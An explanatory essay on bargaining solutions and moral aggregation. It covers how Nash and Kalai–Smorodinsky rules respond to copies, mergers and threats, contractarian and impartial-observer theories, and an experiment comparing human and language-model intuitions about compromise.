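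The ROSE value gives Ann 16.5 and Bo 17.5, which converts to 5.5 and 3.5. These are the payoffs from the fair coin toss, which no weighted sum could single out. The coin toss is still the ROSE point if a mismatch gives Bo 1, because that does not change what either player could get by moving first. Other games can have several ROSE points, and Diffractor has not proved that every game without payments has one. Another difficulty is that each player must be equally likely to get the initiative, which is another way of giving them equal bargaining strength.

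### When the parties use different rules

Ann would prefer the Nash solution to the others here, while Bo would prefer the egalitarian one. Nalebuff (2019) expects this kind of disagreement in practice, because people can judge a split by what each side gains or by how much each gives up relative to its ideal, and each side will choose the view that favours it. He describes a negotiation in which his company and a partner 2,000 times its size had to decide how to divide the \$5 million a deal would save, because the partner could buy ingredients more cheaply.

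Kıbrıs describes a game by Eric van Damme in which each party declares a bargaining rule. If the rules disagree, the game removes any outcome that gives a party more than its own rule does, then applies both rules again to what remains. Suppose Ann declares the Nash rule, which gives her 5.67, and Bo declares the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives him 3.47. That is slightly more than they can have together. After the first cut, Ann's rule still gives her 5.67, but Bo's gives him 3.43, and repeated cuts eventually lower his share to 3.40. Van Damme proved that for a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both parties to declare the Nash rule.

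Nash's fourth axiom says that removing other options never changes his rule's choice, so a party who declares the rule keeps making the same demand. The same would be true of the egalitarian rule here. If Ann declared the Nash rule and Bo the egalitarian rule, Ann would keep asking for 5.67 and Bo for 4.25, and they would never agree. Van Damme's result therefore supports the Nash rule only if the parties accept his limits on which rules they may declare.

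Other models of negotiation also lead to the Nash solution. In one, the parties take turns making offers until one accepts, and the result approaches the Nash solution as they become more patient. This makes the Nash solution a natural prediction for two equally placed, self-interested bargainers. Treutlein suggests that it could also serve as a focal point.

People who cannot agree on a rule can still limit the damage. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide \$100, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. A responder who always accepts invites unfair offers, but one who rejects every offer below what they consider fair can never make a deal with a proposer who thinks a slightly smaller share is fair. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has recommended rejecting unfair offers just often enough to make them unprofitable. A responder who considers an even split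 fair and is offered *x* dollars, where *x* is less than 50, rejects with probability (50 − *x*)/(100 − *x*).

| Offer to the responder | Probability of rejection | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **\$50** | 0 | \$50 | \$50 |
| **\$40** | 1/6 | \$50 | \$33.33 |
| **\$25** | 1/3 | \$50 | \$16.67 |
| **\$10** | 4/9 | \$50 | \$5.56 |

If the proposer sincerely believes that 60/40 is fair, the responder still accepts five times in six. The proposer expects \$50, the same as from an even offer, and the responder expects \$33.33. If the responder rejected unfair offers slightly more often, the proposer would lose money by making them. The strategy works with any idea of fairness, including an unreasonable one, so it does not help decide what is fair.

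Ann and Bo could use it too. Suppose Ann insists on the Nash solution and Bo thinks the egalitarian one is fair. Bo would agree to Ann's coin with probability 3/4, so that Ann would expect three quarters of 5.67, or 4.25, which is what Bo thinks she should get. Bo would expect 2.55. If he gave in, he would get 3.40, but Ann would then have no reason to offer him anything better.

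## Copies, mergers and splits

Bo could try to get onto the list of players twice instead of arguing with Ann about which rule is fair. Whether this helps him depends on the rule, and on whether what Bo gets is counted in full for each name or divided between them.

### Two names for one set of payoffs

Suppose first that Cy is a separate player who receives whatever Bo receives. If *q* is again the probability of X, the Nash product is now (3 + 5*q*)(5 − 3*q*)², which is largest when *q* is 7/45 instead of 8/15. Ann then gets 3.78, and Bo and Cy get 4.53 each. Doubling Bo's power in the weighted Nash rule gives Ann and Bo the same payoffs.

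The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does not change. Cy's aspiration is 5, the same as Bo's, so a coin that gives Bo 69% of his aspiration also gives Cy 69% of his. The egalitarian solution does not change either, because the coin that gives Ann and Bo 4.25 each also gives Cy 4.25.

Now suppose that Cy does not exist and Bo negotiates under two names, which can divide his payoff between them in any way. Either name could take the whole 5, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each name the same fraction of 5 that it gives Ann of 8. This makes *q* 5/37, and Bo collects 4.59 in total, up from 3.47. The egalitarian rule comes as close as possible to giving Ann and each name equal amounts. It chooses Y for certain, which still leaves each name with only 2.5, against 3 for Ann. Under the Nash rule, the names split Bo's payoff equally and *q* is again 7/45.

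The table gives the probability of X in each case.

| Rule | Bo alone | Cy gets what Bo gets | Bo's two names divide his payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum of payoffs** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Sum after dividing by the range** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Nash** | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| **Kalai–Smorodinsky** | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| **Egalitarian** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

A second name affects each of these rules in at least one of the two cases. The sums are unaffected when the name only divides an existing payoff, because the parts add up to the same total. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules are unaffected when the name comes with its own copy of the payoff.

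Economists have argued about which case is the natural one. Ehud Kalai noticed that a player can often gain under the Nash rule by pretending to be two agents, and recommended the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which prevents this. *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986) objected that his version of the pretence restricts the agents too much to fit anything but a state-controlled economy. If the agents can divide the player's payoff freely, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule rewards the pretence too. Calvo, Zarzuelo and Carca (2000) call the two kinds of replication non-conflictual and conflictual, and extend both to games in which smaller groups can also make deals.

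If the players can pay each other, the protection disappears even when Cy is real. With payoffs in dollars, the best total for three players is \$13, at Y. All three bargaining rules then give each player \$4.33, so Ann gets less than the \$5 she would get with Bo alone. Bo and Cy are now competing with each other for the same money, as Bo's two names were.

The Pareto test is the exception. Adding Cy, an exact copy of Bo, doesn't change its result, because Cy objects to a change only when Bo does. But the test doesn't choose between X and Y, with or without Cy.

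### Numbers as bargaining strength

When players are copied so that *m* of them get Ann's payoff and *n* get Bo's, the Nash rule becomes the weighted Nash rule for two people in which Ann's power is *m* and Bo's is *n*. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, proved that the two-person rules that satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry are exactly those that arise from the symmetric rule by replicating the players.

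With welfare weights of 3 for Ann and 5 for Bo, every point between X and Y has the same total, 34. The rule divides that total in proportion to the number of agents on each side. With two on Bo's side, Ann's part drops from 17 to 11.33, which is 3.78 in her own units. With three, her part would be 8.5, but her part is 9 even at Y, so the rule picks Y for certain and further copies of Bo change nothing.

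Ann can respond by copying herself. Two Anns against two Bos bring *q* back to 8/15, but then each side has a reason to add a third. If making copies takes no resources, neither side has a reason to stop until the outcome reaches X or Y, and under the Nash rule the side that can make more copies does better.

### Three people and a dollar

If having more names is an advantage, giving one up should be a disadvantage. John Harsanyi described this effect in 1977, and it is known as the joint-bargaining paradox or the Harsanyi paradox. Suppose three people can divide a dollar if they all agree, and otherwise get nothing. The Nash solution gives each of them a third, or about 33 cents. If two of them merge and bargain as one player, the pair gets half the dollar, so its members get 25 cents each.

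The same happens if Bo and Cy are two real people who appoint one negotiator with their common payoffs. The rule goes back to *q* = 8/15, and each person's payoff drops from 4.53 to 3.40.

An explanation due to Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues is that the members of a group give up their separate "rights to talk" for a single one. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, makes this precise in a model of the negotiation itself, in which the right to talk is the right to make a proposal:

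1. Each group draws one of its members at random to propose a division, and the other members accept or reject it.
2. If every group accepts its own member's proposal, chance selects one of these proposals, and the other groups vote on it.
3. If someone rejects a proposal, the negotiation starts again with probability *ρ*. Otherwise whoever made the proposal leaves with what they can get alone, and the rest continue. In the second stage, this means the whole proposing group.

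Suppose the pair's proposal is selected with probability *s*, and the pair's expected share is *P*. The proposing side needs to offer the other only what it would expect after a rejection. When the pair proposes, it therefore offers the third person *ρ*(1 − *P*) and keeps the rest. When the third person proposes, the pair gets *ρP*. This gives

*P* = *s*[1 − *ρ*(1 − *P*)] + (1 − *s*)*ρP*,

which simplifies to *P* = *s*. The pair's share equals its chance of making the proposal. If each group has an equal chance, the pair gets half. If the chances are proportional to the number of members, it gets two thirds, and merging costs its members nothing.

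The paradox also depends on the pair acting as one player. In *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, Imai reports earlier work with Naoki Watanabe in which people dividing a dollar can sign binding contracts to share their winnings but still bargain as individuals. These contracts do not affect the division when everyone values each extra cent equally.

They can have one when people are cautious about risk. In Imai's example, player 1's utility is the amount of money received, and the utility of players 2 and 3 is its square root. The Nash solution gives them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of the dollar. If players 2 and 3 appoint a single representative and split the proceeds equally, their combined share drops from 1/2 to 1/3. If they instead sign a contract that pays player 3 in proportion to the square of the pair's winnings, player 3's utility rises linearly with those winnings, so player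 3 bargains like someone who isn't cautious about risk. Player 2 accepts anything that player 3 accepts, and the pair ends up with 2/3. With suitable terms, both members get more than 25 cents.

### When merging pays

The result reverses if any two of the three people can take the dollar by majority vote. The standard tool for such games is the Shapley value, which is the average amount a player adds on arrival when the players arrive in a random order. Under majority rule, the second player to arrive completes a majority and gets credit for the whole dollar. Each player is second a third of the time, so two separate players have a combined value of 2/3. If they merge, they are a majority on their own, and their value rises to 1.

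When everyone must agree, the last to arrive gets the credit. Among three people, two who stay separate include the last arrival two times in three, but if they merge, the merged pair comes last only half the time.

In the vote, merging prevents the outsider from making a deal with just one member of the pair. When everyone must agree, no such deal is possible, so merging only leaves the pair with one voice instead of two. Both effects can occur in one game. Vidal-Puga analyses an example by Stefan Krasa, Akram Temimi and Nicholas Yannelis in which the first two players can each make 1 alone and the third can make 2.69. Either of the first two can make 3.88 with the third, and all three together can make 5.19.

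If the first two players have full information, they can make 2.50 together. When they bargain separately, each has a Shapley value of 1.22. When they bargain as a unit, the pair's 2.50 and the third player's 2.69 add up to the 5.19 that all three could make, so nothing is left to bargain over. Each member of the pair then gets 1.25, slightly more than by bargaining separately.

If the first two players know different things and have no reason to share them truthfully, they can make only 2 together. They get 1.135 each if they stay separate. If they merge, the pair splits a surplus of 0.5 equally with the third player and each member gets 1.125, so merging now makes them worse off. If the surplus is instead divided equally among the three people, the pair gets two thirds of it and each member gets 1.167.

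Merging can also benefit players who negotiate with different people. Chae and Heidhues, in *Bargaining Power of a Coalition in Parallel Bargaining*, show that two players on the same side of two separate markets can gain bargaining power by merging, even though each market has only one buyer and one seller. Their leading example is cable companies that bargain with broadcasters over carrying the broadcasters' channels in different places.

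There is therefore no general answer to whether players should unite or divide, and a method of sharing can be open to manipulation by both merging and splitting. Knudsen and Østerdal (2012), in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, collect results on which methods can rule out gains from one or the other. The dollar example shows why it is hard to rule out both. A method that did so would have to give a merged player exactly what its parts got in total when separate. But a rule that treats interchangeable players alike must give three people a third each and two people half each, so two of the three who merge would see their combined share fall from two thirds to a half.

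Some rules prevent players from gaining by one of the two moves, merging or splitting, in a restricted class of games. In a convex game, a newcomer adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. The Dutta–Ray rule, which selects the most equal division that no group would do better to leave, never rewards a merger in such games, but it can reward a split. When two people must agree on how to divide a dollar, each gets half. If one of them splits in two and all three players must agree, each gets a third, so the player who split gets two thirds in total.

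### Counting a group as one

One repair is to let people bargain in groups and give each group equal power, whatever its size. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, treat a coalition as an institutional player whose preferences come from those of its members. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, in *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, write the rule as a weighted Nash product in which each person's gain has the exponent 1/*c*, where *c* is the size of that person's group. They call the solution a focal point because they prove that five other methods for games with groups give the same outcome in bargaining problems.

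If Bo's two names count as a group, each has an exponent of 1/2. The product is then largest at *q* = 8/15, as if Bo had used one name. The result is the same whether the names share his payoff or divide it.

The joint-bargaining paradox is built into the rule, because two groups dividing a dollar receive equal amounts even if one has two members and the other has one. Bergantiños and colleagues consider this acceptable when nobody can leave their group, citing countries that negotiate over greenhouse gas emissions, each treated as a coalition of local governments. The paradox then gives no one a reason to leave, though it could still seem unfair to a country with many local governments.

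They also mention a version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule with the same discount for group size. In the example of Ann and Bo, the discount works if Bo's two names divide his payoff, because it restores the original *q* of 25/49. It fails if Cy is a real person who has the same payoffs as Bo. The undiscounted rule already gives 25/49 in that case, so the discount corrects for an advantage that Bo and Cy never had. It raises *q* to 0.89 and lowers their payoffs from 3.47 to 2.33 each.

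Any such rule must first determine whether two names belong to one person, which can't be done from the payoffs. Bo's two names can have the same utility functions as two friends who like the same file format. A rule that groups people by preference stops Bo from cheating but also halves each friend's weight. The undiscounted Kalai–Smorodinsky rule ignores how many people share a preference, even without grouping them. A thousand people with Bo's preferences would still get Y only 49% of the time, because Ann, who has a different preference, counts as much as all of them together.

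Grouping by preference also gives agents an incentive to differ. If only exact matches count as copies, Cy can recover his full weight by caring very slightly about the colour of the paper. If near matches count too, we need a threshold, and everyone just inside it loses half their weight over a trivial resemblance to someone else.

### Counting heads

The opposite fix gives a group power in proportion to its size. Vidal-Puga's second procedure does this by giving larger groups a proportionally greater chance to propose. Vidal-Puga (2012) states that the paradox then disappears for convex games, so people lose nothing by bargaining together. But the rule requires a reliable count of each group's members.

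The count includes members who contribute nothing. Suppose two people with equal claims must agree on how to divide a dollar, and each gets 50 cents. Then a third person, who has no say over the dollar, joins the second. Under Vidal-Puga's formula, this group of two gets 67 cents, of which the second person keeps 58 and the third gets 8. The first person is left with 33. Vidal-Puga defends the possibility that such members have bargaining power, since the outcome of a negotiation can depend on its circumstances as well as on what each person contributes. The formula also implies that a negotiator can gain by recruiting someone who contributes nothing.

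In *The axiomatic approach to three values in games with coalition structure*, Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga (2008) compare this with an older size-weighted method by Anat Levy and Richard McLean. When calculating what part of a group could get without the rest, Vidal-Puga reduces the group's weight to reflect the missing members, while Levy and McLean keep it fixed. In the dollar example, the older method gives the second person the full 67 cents and the ally nothing, so adding an ally would cost the second person nothing.

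The same paper reports an argument by Kalai and Dov Samet for weighting groups by size. If we replace each group in a game with its members, who contribute nothing unless their whole group is present, the members' Shapley values add up to what the group gets with a weight equal to its size. For example, if Bo's side is two people who must both sign, it provides two of the deal's three signatures and gets two thirds of the dollar.

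Kalai and Samet also considered the opposite case, in which any single member can act for the whole group. Here one person needs a signature from either of two others, who form the group. That person is credited with the whole dollar unless they arrive first, so their Shapley value is 2/3, and the other two get 1/6 each. The group therefore gets 1/3 in total, less than the 1/2 a single person would get in its place.

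| Members of Bo's side | Share if all must sign | Share if any one can sign |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **2** | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **9** | 9/10 | 1/10 |

A copy strengthens its side if it has a veto, but weakens it if it only gives the opponent someone else to deal with. So the effect of copying doesn't depend on head count alone. Sethi and Yoo, in *Group bargaining*, find something similar in a model of two groups that must each ratify a treaty by a supermajority. A group's total share doesn't depend on its size, but increases with the majority it requires. Larger groups, however, divide their share less equally among their members.

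A rule can also compromise between counting groups and counting heads. *Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) derives a family of rules in which the power of a group of *c* members is proportional to *c* raised to a constant *α*, which can be zero or any positive number. Setting *α* to 0 counts groups, and setting it to 1 counts heads. If we use this power in the weighted Nash rule and set *α* to 1/2, Bo and Cy get 3.98 each, between the 3.40 they get as one claimant and the 4.53 they get as two. This compromise reduces both what someone gains from a false identity and what two real people lose by bargaining together, but it doesn't eliminate either effect.

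False names would be useless if power depended on something that a new name cannot create. For example, investors who divide profits in proportion to the money they put in gain nothing by opening a second account, since two stakes of \$30 earn as much as one of \$60. But dividing power this way gives more weight to people with more money, and two colleagues choosing a file format may have no such stake to measure.

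### When the players are programs

An official register can often settle whether two names belong to one person. It is less clear what a register of programs should list. We could count programs, running copies, or the people the copies act for.

An example from Conitzer and Oesterheld shows how far these counts can differ. Two charitable funds each have \$10,000 to spend. Both value a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units, whichever fund spends it. The first values a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of Town 1 at 3 units, and the second does the same for Town 2. Each fund gets 30,000 units if both clean streets and 40,000 if both fight global warming. Suppose the funds make their decisions with copies of the same program, each copy having its own fund's instructions. A rule that counted programs would then give the two towns a single claim between them.

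If exact copies in identical positions always choose alike, a payoff table that lists them as independent players includes impossible outcomes in which they choose differently. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy, an agent that treats its own choice as evidence of its copy's choice will cooperate, as the agents of Meulemans and colleagues do. An agent that considers only what its choice causes will defect.

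How a program learns determines which of these it does, so it may fail to cooperate with its own copy. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite work in which softmax Q-learners behaved more like the agent that considers only causes. These learners estimate the value of each action from experience and choose actions with higher estimates more often. Other learning methods lead to the evidential behaviour.

Copies may also not know which copy they are, and Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that this can help them cooperate. Suppose two copies must choose between a plan that gives each of them 4 units and a plan that gives the first copy 10 and the second nothing. If each thinks it is equally likely to be either copy, the second plan is worth 5 on average to each, so both prefer the plan with the higher total without having to agree on weights. But once they learn which copy is which, the second copy has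 a reason to back out. This uncertainty also doesn't settle their joint claim against someone like Ann.

Even if programs have interests of their own, it remains unclear how many claims two copies have. Suppose two computers run the same program on the same inputs, and every step matches. If each running copy counts, an operator who adds a second computer to guard against errors doubles the program's weight without changing what it does. If matching copies count only once, the weight doubles as soon as one computer receives a different input, however trivial the difference. It is easier to see why copies should count separately once their histories differ substantially, since one can then do well while the other does badly.

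We could divide a program's original weight among its copies, so that copying never increases the total. But this hurts the original if the copies later disagree. Suppose someone copies Bo without his consent, and the copy comes to prefer X, as Ann does. Under the Nash rule with divided weight, Ann has a power of 1 and Bo and his copy have 1/2 each, so the side that wants X has three times Bo's power. The rule picks X with certainty, and Bo's payoff falls from 3.40 to 2. If all three had full weight, he would get 2.27. Dividing the weight removes the reward for copying oneself, but it gives others a reason to copy Bo and change the copy's preference.

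## What the weights are meant to measure

How much weight Bo's copy should get depends on what the weight is for. Some people rank equilibria to predict what agents will settle on, some to advise agents who want a deal that will last, and some to judge which outcome is morally best. A forecaster will count the copy if it can affect the result, an adviser if it can break the deal, and a moral judge if its life can go well or badly.

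### One game, three answers

Suppose Ann has a device that can lower Bo's utility by 2.8, as in one of the bargaining examples. Cy gets whatever Bo gets from the convention but has no say in it.

A forecaster can leave Cy out but has to include the device. If Ann is willing to use it, the Nash solution with threats gives X for certain. The weights in such a forecast stand for power, and someone can predict X while thinking it unjust.

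An adviser can also leave Cy out, because Cy cannot break the deal. But an agreement that depends on the device may last only as long as the device works. If Ann and Bo want an agreement that both will still accept after the device stops working, the adviser could start from a mismatch, worth 0 to each, and recommend the Nash solution without threats. That solution is a weighted coin toss that selects X with probability 8/15.

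Good advice also has to include a way for the parties to reach the recommended outcome. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) treats this as a separate problem, using the quarrel between Caesar and Bibulus, the consuls of Rome in 59 BC. It scores each policy for each consul by the share of policies he ranks below it, and defines a compromise as a policy for which the lower of the two scores is as high as possible. It then describes a procedure, the multimatum, whose equilibrium outcomes are exactly these compromises.

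A moral judge has a reason to count Cy but no reason to reward Ann for the device. If the payoffs measure each person's well-being on a common scale, they total 12 for X and 13 for Y, so Y is best.

A moral ranking also works differently from a bargaining rule. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) considers an arbitrator who first ranks the alternatives and then picks the best one. It proves that no rational ranking is consistent with the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If a rational ranking has to follow expected utility, Ann and Bo's game shows the difficulty, because both solutions choose a coin toss and no such ranking puts a coin toss above both X and Y.

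### Morality as a bargain

Contractarians think that moral judgement needs no standard beyond what rational people would agree to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* calls David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) the most complete and influential modern version. In his account, people care about their own aims and know their own strengths. They gain by becoming people who keep fair agreements with others who do the same, because they can then trust one another and cooperate. Morality consists of the rules these people would agree on.

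To find those rules, Gauthier measures what each party gives up, as a fraction of what it could have gained:

relative concession = (ideal payoff − actual payoff) / (ideal payoff − payoff without agreement).

The parties choose the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. For Ann and Bo, this is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, where each concedes about 31%. In 2013 Gauthier began describing the parties as cooperators rather than as bargainers who each maximize their own utility. Cooperators leave no joint gains unused and make the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. A proportionate gain is 1 minus a relative concession if we measure both from the same starting point, so Ann and Bo would still choose the same coin.

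Under either version, people's payoffs depend on their bargaining power. If Bo can do some of his work alone, so that he gets 1 from a mismatch, his payoff from the deal rises from 3.47 to 3.64. People who can neither help nor harm the others have nothing to bargain with, so they are left out because the others gain nothing by including them. Their inability to sign a contract is not the reason, as Eggers points out in *Applied ethics*, since the agreement is hypothetical and nobody else has signed it either.

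### Threat advantage

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), denied that "to each according to his threat advantage" could be a principle of justice. Gauthier agreed that Ann's device should not count. He rejected Harsanyi's proposal to start the bargain from the threat point and James Buchanan's proposal to start it from whatever happens when nobody cooperates. His own starting point excludes anything people gained by making others worse off, a condition he adapted from John Locke. Ann could improve her position with the device only by harming Bo, so bargaining starts from a mismatch worth 0 to each, and the device gains her nothing. Gauthier's argument is practical. People who accept a bargain under coercion have little reason to keep it once the coercion stops.

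This answers the complaint about threats, but Rawls wanted to remove other advantages too. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later passage in which Rawls says a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time. Rawls mentions wealth and native endowments alongside threat advantage. Bo's ability to work alone may be a native endowment. Gauthier's condition lets Bo benefit from it because having it harms nobody.

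It is also unclear whether Gauthier is entitled to the condition. If it is a moral rule, the agreement depends on part of the morality it was supposed to produce. If it is a strategy, Bo can refuse to deal with anyone who uses such a device, but Ann can refuse any deal that ignores her device. Self-interest alone doesn't determine who should give way.

### An observer who might be anyone

Harsanyi's other well-known argument for adding up utilities, the impartial-observer theorem, removes bargaining power altogether. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state its two main premises:

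1. One prospect is at least as good as another exactly when a rational, sympathetic observer with an equal chance of taking anyone's place would like it at least as much.
2. When the observer imagines taking Ann's place, the observer also takes on her tastes, and so ranks prospects as she does.

If the observer's preferences follow expected utility, the moral ranking follows a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. But the equal chances do not determine the weights. Suppose the observer gives a value of 0 to being either Ann or Bo in a mismatch, a value of 1 to being Ann under X, and a value of *b* to being Bo under Y. On that scale, X is worth 0.4*b* to Bo and Y is worth 0.375 to Ann, so the observer's expected utilities are

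X: ½(1) + ½(0.4*b*)  and  Y: ½(0.375) + ½(*b*).

Y is better when *b* is above 25/24 (about 1.04). An observer who thinks Bo's best outcome is 5% better to live through than Ann's will therefore choose Y, while one who thinks the two are equally good will choose X. Both observers respect Ann's and Bo's own preferences, because those preferences include no comparison between being Ann and being Bo.

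To get equal weights, we have to assume that we can compare people's levels of well-being, and that it makes no moral difference who is at which level. Let *u* be Ann's utility at a given level of well-being and *v* be Bo's, both scaled so that their sum gives the moral value. An outcome with Ann at level 5 and Bo at level 2 must then be as good as the reverse:

*u*(5) + *v*(2) = *u*(2) + *v*(5).

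It follows that *u*(5) − *u*(2) = *v*(5) − *v*(2). The same holds for any two levels, so a given improvement adds the same amount to the total whoever receives it. This is a good argument for equal weights once we know how well off each person is. But it doesn't provide a way to find that out, so we can't use it to decide between the two observers.

Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing their place in society. But his parties represent social classes, are not allowed to use probabilities, and choose the arrangement that is best for the worst off. Harsanyi's observer would accept a worse outcome for the worst off if the average were high enough.

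### When utility isn't well-being

Sen and Weymark's objection, that the utilities may not measure well-being, applies to this theorem too. If utility is again the square root of well-being, giving everyone's utility the same weight makes a small gain in well-being count three times as much for someone at level 1 as for someone at level 9. The theorem then supports prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

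On Harsanyi's premises, then, if it is right for people to be cautious when gambling with their own well-being, it is right to favour the worse off to the same degree. To reach utilitarianism, we need the further premise that only expected well-being matters to a person, so that a fair double-or-nothing bet on all their well-being is as good for them as keeping what they have. The philosopher John Broome finds this implausible at first sight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence, which is that equal weights require everyone to have the same attitude to risk, and risk neutrality seems less arbitrary than any particular degree of caution. This gives neutrality some support but does little to make the bet more attractive.

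Even if we could measure well-being perfectly, maximizing the total could leave some people with nothing, a result many people reject. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that gains far more from resources than anyone else does. Suppose Ann has to share a dollar with a being that gets 100 times as much well-being from every cent. Maximizing total well-being gives Ann nothing. Maximizing the sum of the square roots of their well-being gives her about one cent. The Nash solution gives each of them 50 cents, assuming they both get nothing if they disagree.

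An even split makes sense as advice if Ann can refuse to share, but it needs more defence as a moral judgement. The Nash rule treats the factor of 100 as a change of unit, so it treats a being with huge gains the same as one that only reports its gains in larger numbers. Someone who defends the even split and believes the gains are real has to explain why they should not count for more.

### Those who cannot act

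Animals, future people and some people with severe disabilities can gain or lose a great deal from other people's choices without having any influence on those choices. Contractarians have tried to include these groups. Lawrence Becker proposed an insurance scheme that would give a dignified standard of care to anyone who needs it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, self-interested people probably wouldn't agree to it, because those who know they are healthy would not want to pay the same premiums as everyone else. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argue that disabled people contribute by building trust, which makes all agreements easier to enforce. But their argument doesn't cover people who can't form relationships of trust.

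The philosopher Andrew I. Cohen proposed an indirect route for animals. Suppose, to adapt the encyclopedia's example, that Ann will make a deal with Bo only if he accepts that her dog, Rosko, has moral standing of his own. If Bo agrees, he owes duties to Rosko as well as to Ann. In *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* (2016), Cohen argues that contractarianism can be more inclusive in this respect than its critics and even Gauthier suggest, and can require what we ordinarily call "decent treatment" for many animals. The objection is that Rosko's protection then depends on Ann's affection and bargaining position. A stray that nobody cares about gets no protection, although it can suffer as much as Rosko.

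Harsanyi's observer includes animals if the observer might turn out to be one. Someone then has to compare being a dog with being a person, which is much harder than comparing being Ann with being Bo. *Contractualism and Animals* describes Rawls's version as one in which rational agents choose the rules without knowing their own particular qualities, such as their intelligence. But if they know they are rational agents, and if no animals are, as the chapter assumes for simplicity, then they know they will not turn out to be animals.

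Future people cannot offer today's bargainers anything or punish them for breaking a deal, so they get no share of Gauthier's bargain in their own right. The observer can include them, but the list of people isn't fixed if our choices affect who will exist. Suppose one policy leads to ten people with a well-being of 8, and another leads to the same ten people at 8 and ten more at 4. An observer with an equal chance of being anyone who exists prefers the first policy, because its average is 8 and the second's is 6. If the observer might also be one of the ten who never exist under the first policy, and non-existence counts as 0, the averages are 4 and 6, and the second policy wins. Giving everyone on the list an equal chance is impartial in both cases, but the ranking depends on who is on the list.

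### Counting Rosko twice

Perhaps we don't need to list Rosko if Ann already cares about him. Suppose Ann and Bo have to decide whether to keep a shared yard as a lawn or pave it. The table shows how well each option serves Ann's own interests, Bo's and Rosko's, on a common scale.

| | Ann's own interests | Bo | Rosko | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lawn** | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| **Paving** | 6 | 9 | 1 | 16 |

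If Ann cares about Rosko's welfare as much as her own interests, her utility is 4 + 5 = 9 for the lawn and 6 + 1 = 7 for paving. Adding Bo's numbers gives 13 and 16 again, so we count Rosko's welfare once if we leave him off the list. If we list him, the totals become 18 and 17, and the lawn wins only because we have counted his welfare twice.

Forecasters and advisers should use Ann's whole utility function and leave Rosko off the list. She will resist paving, and a model based only on her own interests would wrongly predict that she'd welcome it. Gauthier nevertheless wanted to exclude people's concern for others from the bargain. Donald Hubin objected that real people would not keep to an agreement that ignored what they care about. Susan Dimock defended the exclusion, arguing that others can exploit those who care, especially women raised to put other people first.

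A moral judge should instead list Rosko and remove the part of Ann's utility that reflects concern for his sake. Otherwise his weight would depend on how much people care about him, so a dog with three equally devoted owners would count three times and a stray would not count at all. But if Ann would be miserable watching Rosko on the concrete, her misery is a further loss, and including it isn't double counting. Her choices alone may not show how much of her preference for the lawn comes from concern for Rosko and how much from wanting to avoid that misery.

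Representing animals through the people who defend them also works poorly with rules that ignore units. Under the Nash rule, someone who cares about the welfare of a million hens has no more weight than someone who cares only about their own comfort. Listing the hens as bargainers would be worse, since each hen would have a veto, as the jailer does.

### What people call a good compromise

Experiments can show which rule people find reasonable. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals that affected three equally large groups. The proposals cut waiting times, travel times or the cost of a visit, or added years of life. In one scenario, a proposal saved the groups \$1, \$101 and \$101 per visit, and another saved each group \$51. The first has the higher sum (203 against 153), but the second has the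 higher product (132,651 against 10,201).

The participants were workers in the United States on the online platform Mechanical Turk. Of 3,239 people who took a test on reading charts, 646 passed. Each of the four conditions had 102 participants, who judged four scenarios each. One group saw a chart in which the proposal with the highest sum had the largest area, another saw a chart in which the proposal with the highest product had the largest volume, a third saw both charts, and a fourth saw neither. In the main set of scenarios, each group gave 216 answers to cases where the two rules disagreed.

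| Chart | Chose the highest product | Chose the highest sum |
|---|---|---|
| **Area** | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) |
| **Volume** | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) |
| **Both** | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) |
| **Neither** | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) |

People did not choose the sum even when they saw the chart designed to display it. They also preferred the product to Rawls's rule of helping the worst-off group, and to a sum with a penalty for inequality, except at two settings of the penalty where the rules never disagreed. The answers given without charts are less reliable. When the two rules recommended the same proposal, only 42% of those answers matched it, compared with 64% to 76% of the answers given with charts.

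Moore and colleagues gave language models the same scenarios, with written descriptions of the calculations instead of charts. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people did. When the rules agreed, its answers in the main set were better than chance only if it was given the description of the product alone. GPT-4 could do both calculations when asked, so arithmetic does not explain the failure. Smaller models were closer to chance. All of these models date from early 2024 or before, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

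The human results are clear, but they don't show that people reject adding up utilities. The proposal with the highest product also has the highest sum of logarithms, so someone who thinks the first \$50 of savings matters more than the next \$50 may choose the even proposal because its total utility is higher. In the example above, taking the square root of each saving is enough to make the even proposal's total higher, at about 21.4 compared with 21.1 for the other. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to measure how much each saving is worth to the people who receive it.

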